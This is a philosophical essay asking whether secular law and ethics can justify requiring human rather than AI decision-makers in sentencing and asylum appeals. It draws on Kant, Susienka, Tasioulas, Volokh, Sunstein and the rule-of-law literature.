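# Can secular law and ethics alone show that human beings are irreplaceable in legitimate decision-making?

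## The claim, and what would count as a secular justification

Many people believe that some decisions about a person are legitimate only if a human being makes them. The usual examples are prison sentences, orders removing children from their parents, and asylum rulings. For most of the history of law, this belief made little practical difference because only human beings could make such decisions. AI systems can now read a case file, apply the law to it and write reasons, so courts and ministries have an alternative to human decision-makers, and the belief needs a defence.

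Religious writers defend the claim that human beings are irreplaceable in legitimate decision-making on the grounds that God made them in his own image. Secular writers hold that the rule of law and ordinary ethical reasoning are enough to support it, and that a state wrongs a prisoner if it lets a machine decide the sentence, whether or not God exists. Some critics think this secular defence fails and conclude that a good enough machine may decide. Others accept its conclusion but think that secular writers reach it only by borrowing from religion.

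The Catholic Church set out the religious position in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education issued in January 2025. The Vatican traces a person's worth to "being created in the image of God", and holds that an unconscious patient has that worth as fully as anyone. It also holds that humans, unlike machines, are moral agents, who decide freely and accept the consequences. It quotes Pope Francis, who said that a machine makes a technical choice among options, while human beings "in their hearts are capable of deciding". The practical rules vary in strictness. The Vatican says that decisions about a patient's treatment must never pass to AI, and that people must bear ultimate responsibility for any decision they make with it. In the workplace AI should "assist, not replace, human judgment". The Vatican asks only for caution with algorithms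 that judge people on their past behaviour, though its reason also applies to courts: such systems must not shut out mercy, or the hope that people can change.

Pope Leo XIV followed with an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. He signed it on 15 May 2026 and it was released on 25 May, according to the Vatican's official notice, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, the Oxford philosopher Harcourt reports that Leo asks for clarity about who is liable when AI goes wrong, and warns that making AI more moral is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few". Harcourt replies that the special dignity of human beings needs no theological foundation.

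In November 2026 the leaders of the AI companies began to argue publicly about handing human authority to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will, and insisting that AI stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes handing governance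 to AI but sees a strong case in many instances for letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug. An asylum ruling is hard to classify under that distinction because it is both a task, in which someone reads a file and produces a document, and an act of governing.

### Three claims in one word

"Irreplaceable" can express three different claims, and arguments about AI judges often slide from one to another.

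Irreplaceability of worth is the claim that no other person or thing can replace a person's value. If parents lose a child and later have another, the new child does not replace the one they lost. The claim covers infants and people in comas because it does not depend on what a person can do.

Irreplaceability of role is the claim that certain decisions are legitimate only if a human being makes them. The role does require ability, because a person in a coma cannot hear an appeal, but it does not require a particular person. Courts routinely replace one judge with another, and this is not thought to make their rulings less legitimate. So a judge whose worth is irreplaceable, as everyone's is, can still be replaced in office by another human being. European judges have made the role claim without relying on theology. In the Ljubljana Statement of May 2025, quoted in *Towards a New Grammar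 of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026), they hold that AI "should never replace human judges" and appeal to the administration of justice and the rule of law.

Someone can accept the claim about human worth without accepting that humans must have a role in making decisions. They might believe that every asylum seeker is infinitely precious and conclude that each deserves the most accurate decision-maker available, whether human or machine.

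The remaining claim is that no machine can do the job well enough. This concerns present ability, so it could become false as machines improve. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The models got 72% of the facts right on average, but under 40% of the legal reasoning. The paper takes these results to reaffirm that "accountability remains inherently human". That may be true, but exam marks cannot show it, because a human candidate who fails is still accountable for what he wrote, and a machine might pass without being accountable for anything.

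In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A passenger sues her friend, the driver, after a car accident, and the court must choose between the law of Kansas, which caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and the law of Nebraska, which has no cap. In some versions the court sits in Wyoming, where a fixed rule points to the law of the state where the accident happened. In others it sits in South Dakota, where a looser standard points to the law of the state where both parties live. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing.

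The experiment used one dry question with two possible answers, unlike an asylum hearing, and the experimenters had decided in advance which answer counted as correct. Posner and Saran themselves raise a more serious doubt, which is that judges who depart from the textbook answer may be using discretion that the law gives them, or trying to do justice. Following the rules perfectly could even be a fault in a judge if legal realists are right. They hold that judges decide partly on moral and policy grounds, and they have long argued that departures from the textbook answer help the law to develop and the public to accept it.

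An earlier experiment by Posner and Saran (2026), *Judge AI*, supports the same conclusion. They gave the older GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided. Like law students before it, the model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas the judges gave precedent less weight and leaned towards the sympathetic defendant. Better models will not settle what good judging is, and Posner and Saran conclude that whether AI can replace judges "may depend less on AI's progress than on jurisprudential puzzles".

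Anyone who opposes AI judges only because the machines are not good enough will therefore lose that objection if the machines improve enough. The Vatican's note contains both kinds of claim. A more capable system could disprove its statement that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", but no test score could disprove its claim that only humans are moral agents. Amodei has also made the role claim without relying on the limits of machines. Mills reports that he expects people will often "want to stay in charge", even where an AI system would decide better.

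### One appeal, refused twice

A hypothetical case can separate the role claim from worries about quality. Suppose a woman appeals against a refusal of asylum, but she does not qualify on the evidence and the law. In one version, a human judge reads the file, hears her and refuses the appeal. In the other, an AI system authorised by the legislature to decide the appeal considers the same evidence and refuses it with the same written reasons, word for word. Has anyone wronged her in the second version but not in the first?

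If she can ask only for a correct ruling and good written reasons, the answer must be no. To answer yes, one has to find something the judge gives her that the system does not, and that a copy of the judgment would not show. The example has her lose the appeal because the loser most needs a reason to accept the result. It deliberately leaves open whether the written reasons are the ones that produced the ruling. They may not be, whether the ruling came from a machine or from a human judge who made up his mind in the first five minutes.

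In real asylum systems, the line between human and machine deciders is already less clear than in the imagined appeal. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses two generative AI tools in every asylum decision, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* by the campaign group Open Rights Group. One summarises the asylum interview and the other searches policy documents. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) explains that the official who decides reads the summary, while the applicant may correct the interview record but may not see the summary. The Home Office checked 203 summaries and 45 failed. Its spokesperson, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), maintains that "trained caseworkers", not the tools, make the decisions. Formally, then, every decider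 is human. Because one decider in the imagined appeal is entirely human and the other entirely machine, it leaves out the question of how much a person decides when a machine has chosen what he reads.

### Person, legitimacy, rule of law

Companies can be persons in law, but the sense that matters for the asylum seeker is the ethical one, in which a person is someone whose interests count for their own sake and to whom others can owe reasons. All human beings are persons in this sense. The definition has to leave open whether anything else could be one, because if "person" meant "human being", much of the argument against machine judges would be true by definition and would persuade nobody.

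In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) define legitimacy as the conditions under which one party's power over another is morally permissible. They distinguish this from what the public believes to be legitimate. Enron, for example, was well regarded until its misconduct came out. A survey of whether most people trust AI judges would therefore do little to show whether their power is legitimate. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, Stone and Mittelstadt evaluate power by who holds it, how they use it and for what ends. Accuracy belongs under "how". They point out that being far better than your friend at managing money doesn't give you the right to run your friend's finances. By the same reasoning, an AI system doesn't gain the right to decide cases by outperforming every judge in the country.

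The rule of law is the ideal that those in power act under public, general, stable rules which officials follow. Thin conceptions, such as the legal theorist Lon Fuller's eight principles, concern the form of the rules and how officials apply them. Thick conceptions also require the rules to have certain content, usually basic rights, so a law permitting torture would violate the rule of law even if it were clear and faithfully applied.

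### How secular is secular?

A justification is secular in a weak sense if it has no theological premises, such as claims about God, scripture or revelation. This standard is easy to meet, and many nonreligious doctrines are as contentious as any religious one.

Public reason, an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, sets a higher standard. It requires the basic terms of political power to be justified by reasons that citizens of different faiths and philosophies can all accept. As Stone and Mittelstadt summarise him, such reasons draw on common sense and uncontroversial science, and the rule of law is one of them. Rawls intended the requirement for constitutional fundamentals, and Stone and Mittelstadt argue that public reasons cannot settle matters of detail. Reasonable people will never agree, for instance, on how many harmless defendants a court may lock up to catch one dangerous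 one. Stone and Mittelstadt allow an exception for technology that has become part of the basic structure of society. Who may exercise judicial power seems to be a question of that basic kind, so Rawls's test probably can be applied to the role claim.

The strictest standard rules out disputed anthropological commitments, which are claims about what human beings are or what makes them special. The table applies the three standards to four premises from the debate.

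| Premise | No theology | Public reason | No contested view of human nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| God made human beings in his image | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Rational beings have a worth beyond price because they can legislate morally for themselves (Kant) | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Citizens are free and equal | Passes | Passes | Disputed |
| Officials must follow the rules they have announced | Passes | Passes | Passes |

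The idea of the free and equal citizen is hard to classify. Rawls treated it as a purely political idea that believers and unbelievers could share while disagreeing about the soul. Critics reply that nobody can call people free and equal without some view of what people are. If the critics are right, very few political arguments meet the strictest standard, and failing it would not be a particular weakness of the secular case against machine judges. Public reason seems the fairer test for a rule that the state will enforce on everybody.

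### The argument in four steps

Secular writers differ in emphasis, but most of what they say fits one pattern:

1. Binding decisions about a person are legitimate only if they meet the requirements that the rule of law and ethics place on how officials reach them.
2. Only a decider with certain characteristics can meet those requirements.
3. Human beings have these characteristics and machines do not.
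4. None of this rests on theology.

If the first three steps are true, the AI system's refusal of the appeal is illegitimate even though it is correct. Step 4 only describes the kind of argument used to reach that conclusion.

The four steps go from how officials decide to who may decide. Stone and Mittelstadt warn against a similar inference, that deciding well entitles someone to decide. But they accept that officials can lose legitimacy by deciding in a forbidden way, and the argument relies only on that.

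As it stands, though, the argument does not specify which "certain characteristics" it means. They could be conscious understanding, being able to answer for a decision, or sharing the vulnerability of the person on trial. The argument works only if a lawful decision requires a characteristic that machines lack. If that characteristic is demanding, such as conscious experience, it is easier to say that machines lack it but harder to show that a lawful decision requires it. A modest requirement, such as applying rules consistently and giving reasons, is easy to defend, but machines may already meet it.

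Step 1 faces the objection that legitimacy depends on results. Some theorists hold that power is legitimate when it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative, and on that view the two refusals are equally good. Others hold that democratic authorisation is enough, so if an elected legislature has validly given the system the job, the process need not meet any further condition. The scope of step 1 is also a problem, because an automatically issued parking fine is binding and few people think it illegitimate. Defenders of human judges must either specify which binding decisions they mean or settle for a pro tanto reason, which favours a human decider but can be outweighed by other considerations.

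A critic of step 2 can say that the requirements apply to institutions. A tribunal can publish its rules, give reasons, hear appeals and compensate for its errors, much as a company can keep a contract without having a mind. If the tribunal as a whole is accountable to the asylum seeker, it may not matter that the component that wrote her refusal cannot be.

Step 3 could be undermined by advances in engineering and by how some judges work. If "machines do not" means only that they do not yet, the conclusion holds only until they do. And a judge who skims the file and signs a clerk's draft may have every capacity the argument names but use none of them. In that case, the appellant gains little from the judge being human.

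Step 4 draws the hidden-premise objection, which is that secular arguments rely on premises about human worth that cannot be defended in secular terms. RealClearReligion's *Why “Image of God” Still Matters in a Secular Age* (2025), for example, argues that democracy cannot sustain its moral structure once people forget its theological foundation. Someone who raises this objection does not dispute the first three steps. She may be sure that only a human being should hear the asylum appeal but deny that an atheist can explain why.

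## From the worth of each person to the need for a human decider

Many people who want a human being to decide the asylum appeal would cite the appellant's worth. They would say that she is a person and that a machine should not settle a person's future. This argument moves from irreplaceability of worth to irreplaceability of role, so it needs a further premise about how a person's worth bears on who may decide about her.

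### Price and dignity

The best-known secular account of irreplaceable worth is Immanuel Kant's. His *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) distinguishes things that have a price from things that have a dignity. A thing has a price if "something else can also be put in its place as its equivalent". A pen has a price, for example, because another pen that writes as well can replace it. Nothing can replace a person in this way, because a person has dignity, which allows no equivalent. Kant bases this dignity on autonomy, the capacity of rational beings to live by moral laws they give themselves. He concludes that we must never use humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, merely as a means.

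Kant's own examples make it hard to derive the need for a human judge from the worth of each person. He says that skill and hard work have a market price. Finding the right precedent and applying it correctly is a skill, so by his test anything that does it equally well can take over the work, although nothing can replace the person who used to do it. He puts some qualities we hope for in a judge above price, such as benevolence from principle, and locates their worth in the person's disposition rather than in the results. That explains why a benevolent judge is admirable, but it doesn't show that the people who come before her have a right to one.

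Kant also attributes dignity to all rational beings, human or not. If a machine ever became a rational being in his sense, it would have dignity too, and his theory would give no reason to bar it from serving as a judge.

Some readers of Kant deny that dignity is a kind of value. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, takes it to be a status. On his reading, those who have it are the ones who count when we ask whether everyone could act on a given principle. A legislature could use this reading to decide whose standpoint to consider when it writes the rules for asylum appeals, but not to decide who should apply them.

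### Why a duplicate will not do

Merritt points out in *Love, Respect, and Individuals* that Kant never quite says that persons are not interchangeable. His theory might even seem to imply that they are. The philosopher Robin Dillon objected that Kantian respect responds only to a person's rational nature. Since everyone has that, it seems to make no difference which person we respect.

Velleman (1999), in *Love as a Moral Emotion*, answers Dillon with a puzzle from childhood. Adults tell a child that she is special and irreplaceable, and then tell her that everybody is. If they explain that no one else is quite like her, they have only given a description that she alone happens to fit. Someone else could in principle fit it too, so she would still be replaceable, even if no replacement could be found in practice.

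Velleman's solution is to separate judging a value from appreciating it. We can judge that all persons have the same value, on the same grounds, but the right way to appreciate that value is to respond to each person on her own and refuse to compare her with possible replacements. A person can therefore be irreplaceable without being unique. Velleman thinks that respect and love both respond to this value. Respect is the required minimum and keeps us from using people for our own purposes. Love, which is optional, lowers our emotional defences against them. Merritt finds this reply to Dillon too quick. She argues that a virtuous person's respect already depends on the possibility of love, which includes being glad that particular other people exist.

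Grau gives a different explanation in *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*. Suppose a close friend leaves for a distant planet forever, and an exact duplicate takes over her life here. Most people would feel they had lost something, even though the duplicate has every quality they liked in their friend. Nobody feels this about a toaster oven if the new one works as well. Grau attributes the loss to shared history, which the duplicate was not part of. For a similar reason, a parent may treasure a child's clumsy drawing and would not accept a perfect copy in its place.

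Grau's account explains love between people who know each other, and it doesn't extend to courts. The asylum judge has no history with the appellant, and if the appellant's family and friends are dead, she may not be irreplaceable, in Grau's sense, to anyone alive. A court needs the kind of worth that Velleman describes, which strangers also have. Grau's story is still useful because the duplicate also takes over the friend's job, a detail he does not dwell on. Her employer might never notice, and the job is filled even though her friends have lost her.

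### The missing premise

Even if Velleman is right that nothing could replace the appellant, her worth may be a reason to let the machine decide. If she is wrongly refused and sent back to people who kill her, nothing can make up for it, so she has a strong reason to want whichever decider makes fewer wrong refusals.

To reach the opposite conclusion, the argument has to run roughly as follows:

1. Nothing can replace a person's value.
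2. Respect for someone with that value requires that certain decisions about her come from a decider who can recognise it.
3. Only human beings can recognise it.
4. So those decisions are legitimate only if a human being makes them.

The second line is the missing premise. Kant and Velleman don't supply it, because they describe how we should treat persons without asking who should judge them.

Respect may require treating people as individuals. Cen and Raghavan (2022) take this demand seriously in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, but they do not conclude that only humans can meet it. Even statistical tools that work well on average will always misjudge some people through no fault of their own. Cen and Raghavan therefore argue that a decider must be confident that the person is not an exception, and more confident when the possible harm is greater. They compare this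 with the US Supreme Court's decision in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), which rejected automatic death sentences because a court must consider the offender's character and record. More information about the person is not always enough to meet Cen and Raghavan's standard. No forecast could justify confining a newborn for life as a future murderer, however much the forecaster knew about the baby, because too much of what will shape its life has yet to happen.

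This duty of care applies to any decider that relies on data, "whether a machine or machine-aided human". Cen and Raghavan thought people were better than machines at taking in unexpected facts, such as a defendant having dependants, because the tools they had in mind accepted only fixed inputs. But a language model can read whatever the appellant puts in her file, so she can insist on individual treatment without insisting on a human judge.

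### Bearing the moral weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka defends the missing premise more directly, arguing that a machine's decision can be an injustice even when human experts agree that it is correct.

She starts from relationships that already carry duties. Judges owe defendants justice and respect, doctors owe patients care, and citizens have responsibilities to one another. Within these relationships people owe each other recognition respect, a term she takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Showing someone recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that they are a person when deciding how to act. People don't have to earn it, as they do esteem, so a judge owes it even to a murderer he despises.

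Susienka then adds her own premise, that recognition respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight" of a decision that affects the core of someone's life, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. The decider has to endorse the judgment for this particular person, aware of what it will do to that person's life, and take responsibility for it. Holding one another responsible is part of how we recognise each other as moral agents. A judge who merely reads out a machine's conclusion does not enter into that relationship with the defendant. Susienka thinks the machine cannot do so either, because it lacks the self-consciousness, emotions and shared vulnerability that moral judgment needs. In her view, an AI court could therefore treat everyone alike without recognising anyone as an equal.

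Much of the literature on AI and responsibility is about who should take the blame when a machine causes harm. Susienka's concern also applies when there is no harm and nothing to blame anyone for. In the imagined appeal, the judge and the AI system refuse the woman in identical words. Susienka can say that only the system's refusal wrongs her, because in the system's case no one has taken responsibility for deciding that she must go.

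She also argues that people who hand over such decisions damage themselves. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, she holds that democracy depends on citizens' sense of "effective responsibility" for their society, which fades when they stop making hard choices. A judge who must pass a sentence also has to consider whether the law prescribing it is good. Susienka mentions people who refused to obey the US Fugitive Slave Act, which required the return of escaped slaves, and jurors who will not convict under a law they think unjust. She fears that if machines applied the law, people would have fewer occasions to ask whether it deserves obedience.

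Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision on some of the gravest matters, probably those involving liberty, health and close relationships. She leaves the exact limits of this right to public deliberation.

The argument depends on whether recognition respect requires someone to bear the weight of the decision. The right words can be an insult when they come from the wrong source. A widow who learns that software wrote her friend's letter of condolence has reason to be hurt, however good the letter was. But such a letter is meant to express the friend's sympathy, whereas an asylum ruling settles a claim, and the claimant may care only that it is settled correctly. Susienka's argument works only if rulings also express an attitude towards the person. This is plausible for a criminal sentence, which condemns someone on behalf of the community, but seems far-fetched for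 a disputed tax bill. An asylum ruling lies somewhere between the two.

A critic can also accept that the appellant deserves recognition respect but argue that it can come from the legislators who decide to set up an AI tribunal. They might choose the machine because they have thought hard about what a wrong refusal does to a human being. Susienka would reply that responsibility does not count if it is spread so thinly through a community that nobody feels it. She says that she deserves "a judgment about my case", not a report about people who resemble her. That complaint is fair against a risk score based on postcodes but weaker against a system that uses the whole file. It also does not show that respect must come from one individual at the moment of decision, which is what the critic disputes.

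She anticipates the objection that she simply assumes AI systems are not agents. She grants that they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but denies that they can take moral responsibility. Even if they could, she adds, we would have to ask whether to hand our duties to something that lacks the obligations human beings have to one another. This addition would protect her conclusion against advances in engineering, but it would also change her argument. The human judge would then matter because of his relationship to the defendant rather than an ability that machines lack.

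### The dignity of persons and the dignity of an office

Susienka says that handing over decisions degrades human dignity. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), hold that no technology can reduce the dignity people have simply as human beings, though others can fail to honour it. Susienka can agree, since by degrading treatment she means treatment that fails to take a person's dignity seriously.

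According to Tamez and Symons, the dignity that AI can reduce is that of judicial office. Judges gain this standing by appointment and keep it through good conduct, public trust and rituals such as wearing robes. The standing is tied to a setting. In their example, a stranger spits near the feet of Cynthia, an appellate judge on her way to lunch, without knowing who she is. He insults her as a person but does not affect her standing as a judge. A corrupt judge damages the standing of the office, but his own worth as a human being stays the same.

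Tamez and Symons worry about that standing because it depends on the ability to give reasons. A judge who follows an opaque risk score cannot explain the part of the decision that came from the score. Judges who rely on such tools may also lose the habit of reasoning for themselves, or drift towards whichever theory of punishment is built into the tool. A program cannot press a judge to reconsider as a respected colleague can, because the judge can simply ignore it. Tamez and Symons would let AI assist judges but never replace them.

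The prestige of judges gives the asylum seeker little reason to want a human judge. Tamez and Symons accept that a social role's loss of dignity may sometimes be good, and a court that kept human judges to protect their status would be serving the judges. Her interest in reasons is much stronger, since she cannot challenge a refusal that nobody can explain, but a machine that explained its decisions properly might satisfy that interest. Tamez and Symons also admit that courts already tolerate some opacity, because juries deliberate in secret and judges do not explain every ruling. They reply that we can still find a responsible individual in those cases, which is a point about answerability, not status.

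The distinction also weakens Susienka's claim about what deciders lose. A judge who stops passing sentences loses part of his office, but he can still exercise moral judgment as a parent, a neighbour or a voter, and most citizens never sentence anyone. If human judges make more mistakes, and we keep them so that human beings stay practised in moral judgment, we also risk breaking Kant's rule against using people merely as a means, because the people wrongly refused are harmed for the sake of everyone else's moral education. Protecting the agency of deciders can add to the case for a human judge, but that case must also rest on something owed to the appellant herself.

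### An unread file, a willing subject and a fallible judge

By Susienka's standard, a human official who signs the refusal without reading the file fails the appellant just as the machine does, because he has not seriously endorsed the judgment for her. Susienka is also doubtful about officials whose job is to check a machine's output and overrule it when necessary, since they face strong pressure to agree. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warned that such people can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they only partly control. It seems a judge may still take a machine's advice if he thinks it through and makes the conclusion his own. So the right to a human decision has to be a right to have a person actually consider the case, which a signature alone does not prove.

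Good behaviour does not guarantee respect either. Merritt discusses a story by the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch about a woman who thinks her daughter-in-law rude and juvenile. Suspecting herself of snobbery and jealousy, the woman makes an effort to look again, and comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and youthful. She had behaved perfectly towards her all along, so her conduct doesn't change. If a judge owes the appellant an inner effort of this kind, two judges could hear her with equal courtesy and write identical reasons when only one of them had respected her, and an appeal court could not tell which. The law can make attention more likely by requiring a hearing and enough time to read the file, but a judge given both may still be inattentive.

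Suppose the appellant asks for the machine because human judges have long treated her group unfairly and she believes the machine is less biased. Susienka considers such a person and does not want to stop her. But if the appellant can waive her right to a human decision, the machine's ruling in her case is legitimate, and irreplaceability of role needs an exception for people who consent. Susienka's argument about the loss of agency does not fit this exception well, because the appellant cannot waive a loss that falls on judges and other citizens.

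Susienka also cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI. She thinks a society with such results should ask how it came to trust its institutions so little. That is reasonable, but an appellant with an appointment next week can't wait for trust to return. If the human judges the appellant would otherwise face have never seen her as an equal, she may think she gives up very little by accepting an AI decider.

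The hardest case is one in which human judges make many more mistakes than a machine. If 1,000 appellants all have a right to asylum, human judges might wrongly refuse 100 of them and the machine 10. Choosing the human judges would send 90 more people back to danger, while choosing the machine would leave all 1,000 without a human being who takes responsibility for the decision, although 990 of them would get protection. Susienka restricts her claim to high-stakes decisions, but high stakes also make accuracy more important, so they do not by themselves favour the human judge.

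Kant's claim that dignity has no price does not rule out giving up a judge's recognition for a lower error rate, because dignity belongs to persons, including the 90 people, and not to the recognition itself. We may owe the appellants both a judge's recognition and protection from wrongful deportation. Kant's distinction between dignity and price forbids treating any of them as replaceable, but it does not settle which of the two to give them when they cannot have both.

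Tamez and Symons face a similar objection, that fairer outcomes would be worth some loss of judicial standing. They reply mainly that the benefits of algorithmic tools are still too small and uncertain to justify that loss. This reply works only until the tools improve, and GPT-5's perfect score in Posner and Saran's experiment suggests that they already have on narrow legal questions.

Susienka allows that in an imperfect world a machine may sometimes be the best option, all things considered. She asks only that we admit what we are giving up and try to limit the damage. Her argument from recognition therefore gives a pro tanto reason for a human decider, not a strict bar on machines. That reason could settle the matter if the judge and the machine made about the same number of mistakes, but probably not when choosing the judge means 90 extra deportations.

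She does raise one concern that a comparison of error rates leaves out. Each time a state turns to machines because they are quicker or better, it has less reason to train people for the work. If the public later decided, after proper deliberation, that it wanted human judges for asylum appeals, it might find that few people still knew how to do the job.

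## What the rule of law asks of those who decide

The Ljubljana Statement, issued by European judges, appeals to the rule of law in saying that AI should never replace judges. This appeal is risky because people have long described the rule of law as "a government of laws and not of men". If the aim is to move power from people to rules, a machine that applies the rules and has no will of its own might come closer to the ideal than any judge.

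### Fuller's eighth principle

The philosopher John Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), answers this challenge using Lon Fuller's thin conception of the rule of law. Fuller's eight principles, applied to the woman appealing against a refusal of asylum, are as follows:

1. Lawmakers frame the law as general rules, so a minister cannot simply order this woman to leave.
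2. They publish the rules in advance.
3. They do not make rules retroactive. A rule adopted in June cannot disqualify her for the route she took in May.
4. The rules are clear enough for her, or at least her lawyer, to follow.
5. The rules do not contradict one another.
6. They demand only what people can do, so they cannot require a passport that her government refuses to issue.
7. They stay reasonably stable.
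8. Officials act in accordance with the rules they have announced.

Fuller's last principle, congruence, concerns whoever applies the law, while the other seven mainly concern lawmakers. A country with admirable asylum law still fails on congruence if its judges refuse people whom the law protects. Fuller thought congruence the most complex of the eight because officials can destroy it in many ways, including bribery, prejudice, indifference, stupidity and a hunger for personal power. Machines don't take bribes or want power, so the argument for replacing judges looks strongest here. Tasioulas deliberately focuses on congruence. He leaves aside mercy and equity (departing from a rule to avoid injustice), where machines might do worse, and asks whether they would fully deliver even the consistency that people expect of them.

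### Judging the output

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) proposes a test for whether a machine is good enough to be a judge. He calls it the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker in the folk song who raced a steam drill. A program and ten average judges might each write opinions in ten cases, which a panel of ten experts then reads without knowing who wrote which. The experts must be convinced that an opinion reaches the right result, not just that it is well crafted. If the program persuades the panel at least as well as the average judge does, it passes, and Volokh thinks we should in principle accept it as a judge. It doesn't have to match the best judges, because the state cannot staff every court with them.

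Volokh imagines two machines as candidates for judge. Judge Hal has the rules of law programmed into it, while Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the binding precedents, which is nothing like how people follow rules. Volokh would appoint Robby if a panel found its opinions more persuasive. He values a human judge's oath and sense of responsibility only as means to fair and sound results. Tasioulas explains that the British writer Richard Susskind calls this approach "outcome-thinking" and considers it a fallacy to assume that machines can do our work only by copying how we do it.

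Under Volokh's test, the two refusals of the woman's appeal would have to tie, since the panel would be reading the same document twice. Any wrong he finds in the machine's refusal must also be in the judge's. But he intends persuasion to measure how well a judge handles the law and applies it to the facts, and says that finding the facts needs a different test. This gap matters for asylum because many appeals depend on whether the appellant is telling the truth, which a panel cannot check by reading only a well-written opinion.

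### Refugee roulette

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues from the failings of human judges. In *Governing by Algorithm* (2022), he distinguishes bias, which pushes judgments in one direction, from noise, which is unwanted variation between them. In *Noise*, he and his co-authors Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony divide noise into three kinds. A judge may be harsher on the Monday after his football team loses. Some judges may be harsher than others in general. Or two judges may be equally strict on average but strict with different people, one with Chinese applicants and the other with Colombians.

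Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag's *Refugee Roulette* found large differences of this sort in American asylum decisions in the mid-2000s. In Miami's federal immigration court, Colombians had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. In one regional asylum office, the share of Chinese applicants granted asylum ranged from 0% to 68%, depending on the officer. Clerks assigned the cases at random, so differences between the applicants probably explain little of the gap. If the two Miami judges saw similar cases, at least 83 of every 100 Colombians would have got a different decision from the other judge. The problem has lasted, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *For immigrants seeking asylum in Minnesota, success depends partly on which judge* (2024).

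Bail decisions show a similar weakness. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes a study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared American judges with an algorithm that predicts which defendants will commit crimes if released. The strictest judges could have reduced crime by as much while jailing fewer than half as many people. They refused bail too readily to low-risk defendants, and judges in general did badly with the riskiest ones.

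Sunstein argues that an algorithm removes noise altogether because the same program gives the same answer to the same case every time. This is true of a fixed program, but language models often run with some randomness and can react to small changes in wording, so a court would have to test whether similar files got similar answers. Sunstein also accepts that consistent decisions can be wrong. A system that refused every Colombian would be free of noise. Fifty judges make different mistakes, some of which cancel out or come to light when colleagues disagree, whereas a single system can repeat one mistake in every case in the country.

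Tasioulas also points out that not all noise breaks the law. If the law permits sentences of two to four years, two judges who give similar offenders two years and four years have both followed it, though the second offender may fairly complain of unequal treatment. The Miami gap is harder to excuse. Asylum law leaves room for judgment, but hardly enough for rates of 5% and 88% both to result from applying it correctly, so at least one of those judges was probably misapplying it repeatedly.

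The woman in the imagined appeal might prefer the roulette of being assigned a judge by chance. She doesn't qualify for asylum, so a consistent and accurate system will refuse her. A generous judge might let her stay, but the rule of law doesn't entitle her to that luck.

### Freedom from an official's will

A more ambitious argument for machines concerns freedom. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) begins from the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere with her choices intentionally and at will, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because she depends on his remaining kind. The rule of law reduces domination by binding officials to rules. But someone has to decide whether a vague rule covers a particular case, and that decision again depends on the official's will. Sparks and Jayaram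 give the example of police officers who may search anyone they reasonably suspect. Even if citizens approved the standard democratically and can complain afterwards, anyone the officer stops is still at his mercy.

Pettit thinks such discretion is acceptable if people can contest it, have good grounds to trust the official and share control over the law. Sparks and Jayaram doubt that these conditions remove the problem, and think they are hard to meet anyway. An automated system has no will or moods, so in their view it cannot dominate anyone. Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. The asylum seeker can hardly do that in front of a judge who may send her home. She has to worry about seeming too calm or too upset, and about whether he dislikes her. Sparks and Jayaram conclude that automation realises the rule of law more completely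 than human officials do.

They consider the objection that the machine merely carries out the will of whoever built it. They reply that the same is true of statutes and legislators, and that it is still better to live under general decisions made in advance than under an official's decision about you in particular. They add the conditions that the people's representatives must authorise the system, that those it affects must be able to contest its decisions, and that it must give weight only to considerations that everyone can accept as relevant.

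Asylum appeals fit these conditions badly. The appellant has no vote in the country deciding her case, and her opponent is that country's government. If the government also chooses the system, one party has helped to make the judge. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, Kristina Stern, a judge of appeal in New South Wales, raises this worry about courts generally. She expects that judges will neither build the systems they use nor understand how they work, which gives governments and companies a way to influence rulings. She also acknowledges that where politicians already put pressure on judges, a machine might be more independent than a human judge.

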